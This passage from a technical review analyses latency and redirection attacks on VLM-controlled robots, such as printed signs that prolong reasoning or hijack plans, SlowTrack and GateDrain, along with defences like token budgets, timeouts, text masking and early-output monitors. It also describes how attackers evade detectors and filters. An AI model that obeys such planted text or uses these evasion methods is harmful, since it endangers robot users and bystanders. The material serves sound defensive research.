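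Existing limits can also replace a delay with a different failure, because when an answer hits the limit, the robot receives an incomplete answer or none. In tests of AESOP, an attack on systems that combine several models, the defences forced the operator to choose between a collapse in throughput and losing 96.7% of the data. A test should therefore record how often the software cuts off answers as well as how long they take.

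The effects of a short attack last longer when they accumulate. SlowTrack raised the average number of objects the car's software was tracking from about 20 to 1,678. Nearly all of them were false, and they slowed the processing of each later frame. A VLM decision module could have a similar problem if its software adds earlier answers to the next prompt, because one very long answer would slow later decisions. For this reason, Gu and colleagues recommend measuring how many deadlines in a row the system misses and how long it takes to recover after the attack stops.

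When resources are shared, the harm can fall on other users, as happened on the cloud server in the GateDrain study.

The fallback policy determines what happens when an answer comes late. In simulated driving, the car crashed in about 95% of runs under SlowTrack, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. If the car had stopped safely whenever its tracking fell behind, many of those crashes might have been only delays.

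Most of this evidence comes from car perception and shared servers. The formulas also assume that steps run strictly in sequence and that the attack slows only one of them. For a delivery robot, the six conditions are more useful as questions for the developer than for calculating the risk.

### Enforced limits and requests for brevity

Gu and colleagues rank controls on the length of reasoning by the strength of their guarantee:

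| Control | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | Token budget, timeout | A fixed maximum |
| Statistical stopping rule | Conformal Thinking | A bound on risk under stated assumptions |
| Trained brevity | CoT-Valve | Shorter answers in tests; no maximum |
| Request in the prompt | Concise CoT, TALE | None |

An enforced limit doesn't depend on detecting an attack, which matters because attackers can learn to evade detectors. ReasoningBomb, an attack on text-based reasoning models, got past three detectors in more than 98% of attempts.

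Conformal Thinking stops the model once it is confident enough or once more reasoning seems unlikely to help. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the inputs, which an attacker's sign may violate. A sign that keeps the model unsure could also delay the stop.

Training a model to reason briefly can be very effective on ordinary questions. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's parameters, shortened the reasoning for school maths problems from 741 to 225 tokens with an accuracy loss of less than 0.2%. Shorter reasoning lowers cost and saves battery power, but the model could still produce a long answer when it meets an unusual scene.

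A request for brevity is the easiest control to add. Concise CoT, which tells the model to reason briefly, shortened answers by about 48%. TALE estimates a question's difficulty and writes a suitable token budget into the prompt, but the model can exceed it. Road-image tests by Han and colleagues suggest that such requests are weak under attack. The prompt asked for the next decision in one sentence, but the attack texts still prolonged the answers. However, the models may have applied the request only to the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

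Developers need both a token budget and a timeout, because a token budget doesn't limit the time a request spends on the network, in a queue or in input processing. A timeout covers all of these delays if it runs in a separate program on the robot and starts when the camera takes the frame. When time runs out, the software should also cancel the request on the server. Otherwise, the server may keep generating the old answer while the robot's next request waits behind it.

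Both limits should apply to the whole decision. A robot that asks again after an incomplete answer, and then asks a second model to check the plan, makes three calls. At 2.4 seconds each, they take 7.2 seconds, more than the single unlimited answer in the example. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within every local limit and still overload the system. For example, TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack, limited the work of matching objects between frames, but in one configuration an earlier step outside the limit took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

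### What limits cost, and who benefits from a stop

Tight token limits do the most damage in difficult scenes. At the roadworks, the delivery robot's model may need more than 100 tokens to reason well, and the budget cuts off this useful reasoning just as it would cut off reasoning provoked by a sign. The developer could ask for the action before the explanation, so that an incomplete answer still contains a choice. But the model would then choose before reasoning, which may make the choice worse.

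Defences that limit delay can also reject much legitimate work, as two examples from Gu and colleagues' survey show. One defence limited the number of detected objects that a tracker had to process, which restored the tracker's speed almost to normal. With one detector, however, the limit let through only 42% of the objects detected in clean images. The other defence protected a shared server from an attacker with many fake accounts by limiting the total work for unverified users. It cut the longest waits from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the server then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unverified users, up from 2.8%.

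For a robot, the most awkward drawback of a budget is that a safe stop can prolong the delay. Suppose the budget cuts off the answer, the robot stops, and the software then takes a new frame and queries the model again. The sign is still there, so the answer is too long again. Without a budget, the robot would have lost 4.2 seconds on this decision. With the budget and this fallback, it stands still until someone removes the sign or an operator steps in. An attacker who wants the parcel can therefore choose where the robot stops by placing the sign there.

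The limit is still needed, because a robot that keeps moving without a decision is worse, but the fallback should do more than stop the robot. Han and colleagues suggest a structured partial answer, or a smaller model that produces only the robot's decision. The smaller model would process the same sign and might also give it too much attention, so the developer should test it with the same texts. A conventional planner could instead back the robot up along the route it has just driven, or move it to the edge of the pavement, without reading any text. After two failed decisions in the same place, the robot could call an operator.

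The danger of a delay also depends on where the robot stops. An empty pavement is a reasonable place to wait, unlike the middle of a crossing. The developer could require the robot to complete its decision before it enters a crossing, so that a long answer would hold it at the kerb.

### Defences for different attackers

The most direct defence against a stranger with a sign is to reduce the influence of scene text on the robot's plan. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed 20 printed notes, one at a time, in a robot arm's workspace and asked three VLMs to plan a sorting task from photographs. Without a defence, the notes redirected GPT-4o in 27% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5%. Telling the models to disregard text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. A second verification step was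 85% to 100% effective, and masking the text before the image reached the model was 100% effective.

A more precise task description did not protect Gemini from the notes, which succeeded in 41% of trials when the command spelled out the full sorting rule, compared with 21% when the command was short. A similar instruction to ignore text in images was much less effective in Li and Chen's tests.

These defences target wrong choices and may do less against delays. Samarakoon and colleagues found that Gemini often resisted a note by explicitly rejecting it in its reasoning, while GPT-4o tended not to mention it. An explicit rejection takes tokens to generate, so a model could avoid following a sign and still lose time. Masking should prevent both wrong choices and delays, because the model never receives the words. But it would also hide house numbers and genuine diversion signs from a delivery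 robot, and Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may impair tasks that require reading labels.

Han and colleagues propose an early-output monitor, which checks the first part of an answer and intervenes if it looks like the start of a very long one. They base this on their search for effective attack texts, in which a score for the first 32 tokens of each answer had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time (1 means identical ordering). In the slow group, the first 32 tokens took 2.5 to 3 seconds, while some complete answers took more than 80. A monitor could therefore prevent most of the delay.

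That correlation probably overstates how well a monitor would work. Half of the 3,000 answers came from the highest-scoring texts and half from the lowest-scoring, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation. The researchers also used the score to select their texts. An attacker who knew about the monitor could look for texts that delay the model without an unusual opening. On that hardware, the monitor's warning would come at about the same time as the deadline in the barrier example.

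Authenticated images help against someone who changes frames on the network, but not against a poster in the camera's view. A signature alone doesn't show when the camera took a frame, so an attacker could record a signed image of an empty road and send it again later. A signed timestamp lets the server reject the old frame. Liu and colleagues propose attaching information to everything the planner receives, including its source, authority, time, evidence of integrity and the decisions it may influence.

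Timestamps also let permissions expire. Suppose the delivery robot may keep moving for only 2.5 seconds after it takes a frame unless a new answer arrives. In the barrier example, it would start braking after 2.5 metres and stop after 2.75, even without a token budget or a scanner. The motor controller enforces this rule, so the rule still works when the network fails or the model's program hangs. It also prevents the robot from acting on an outdated answer, such as permission to cross that arrives after the light has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot that acts while it computes needs a way to decide when new observations replace an earlier plan. An expiry time is a simple way to do this. If it is too short, though, ordinary variation in response times will make the robot stop and start.

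A local fallback protects against an outage or a jammed connection. It only has to bring the robot to a safe place and keep it there, so it doesn't need to match the cloud model. It should depend as little as possible on whatever the attacker has affected. Liu and colleagues warn that a checker may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model or the same false information. They suggest fast geometric checks at every control step, with slower checks by a large model only when something seems wrong.

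| Attacker | Suitable defence | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a sign that redirects the robot | Less authority for scene text; masking | False signs that the robot has reason to believe |
| Stranger with a sign that delays the robot | Token budget, timeout, expiring permissions | Repeated stops |
| Someone who alters or replays images on the network | Authenticated, time-stamped images | Blocked or delayed images |
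| Someone who jams the link or overloads the server | Local fallback; limits per account | Slower or simpler service |
| Someone who tampers with the camera | Locked housing; comparison with a second sensor | Tampering with both sensors |

### Tests on robots and against attackers who adapt

About half of the 61 defence records in Liu and colleagues' survey list only simulation as the test setting. The other labels can overstate how realistic the test was. The survey lists the three defences against printed notes as tested on a "real robot", but Samarakoon and colleagues used photographs of a robot's workspace, and no robot arm carried out the plans.

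An attacker who adapts knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it. The tests that bear most closely on the defences above compare as follows:

| Defence | Attack | Test setting | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, verification, text masking | Notes that redirect a robot arm | Photographs of a real workspace | No, the same 20 notes each time |
| RoboGuard's plan checks | Harmful instructions | Simulation and a real robot | Not for the drop from 92.3% to 2.3% |
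| TrackShield's limits | SlowTrack | A Jetson computer | No |
| Twelve ways of filtering images | GateDrain | Image classification | Yes, and all twelve failed |
| Early-output monitor | Scene text that delays a robot | Proposed, without a test | No |

TrackShield has the strongest result against delays. On the kind of computer robots carry, it cut missed deadlines from 100% to 0.7%. However, the tests used only existing attacks, none optimised against the defence.

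After the attackers took the image filters into account, at least 99.8% of the images went to the cloud again. The filters included compression, blurring and random resizing, which developers might reasonably expect to destroy a faint computed pattern. They failed the only test against an adaptive latency attacker that Gu and colleagues describe. That test contradicts a summary in which Gu and colleagues write that nobody has tested any of the defences they reviewed against such an attacker.

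There seems to be no published test of expiring permissions on a VLM-controlled robot. An adaptive test of these and other enforced limits would be useful for measuring how long an attacker who knows the limit and the fallback can keep the robot from making progress, and whether the attacker can choose where it stops. Trying to produce a longer answer would teach the tester little, because no sign can make a model exceed a correctly enforced token budget.
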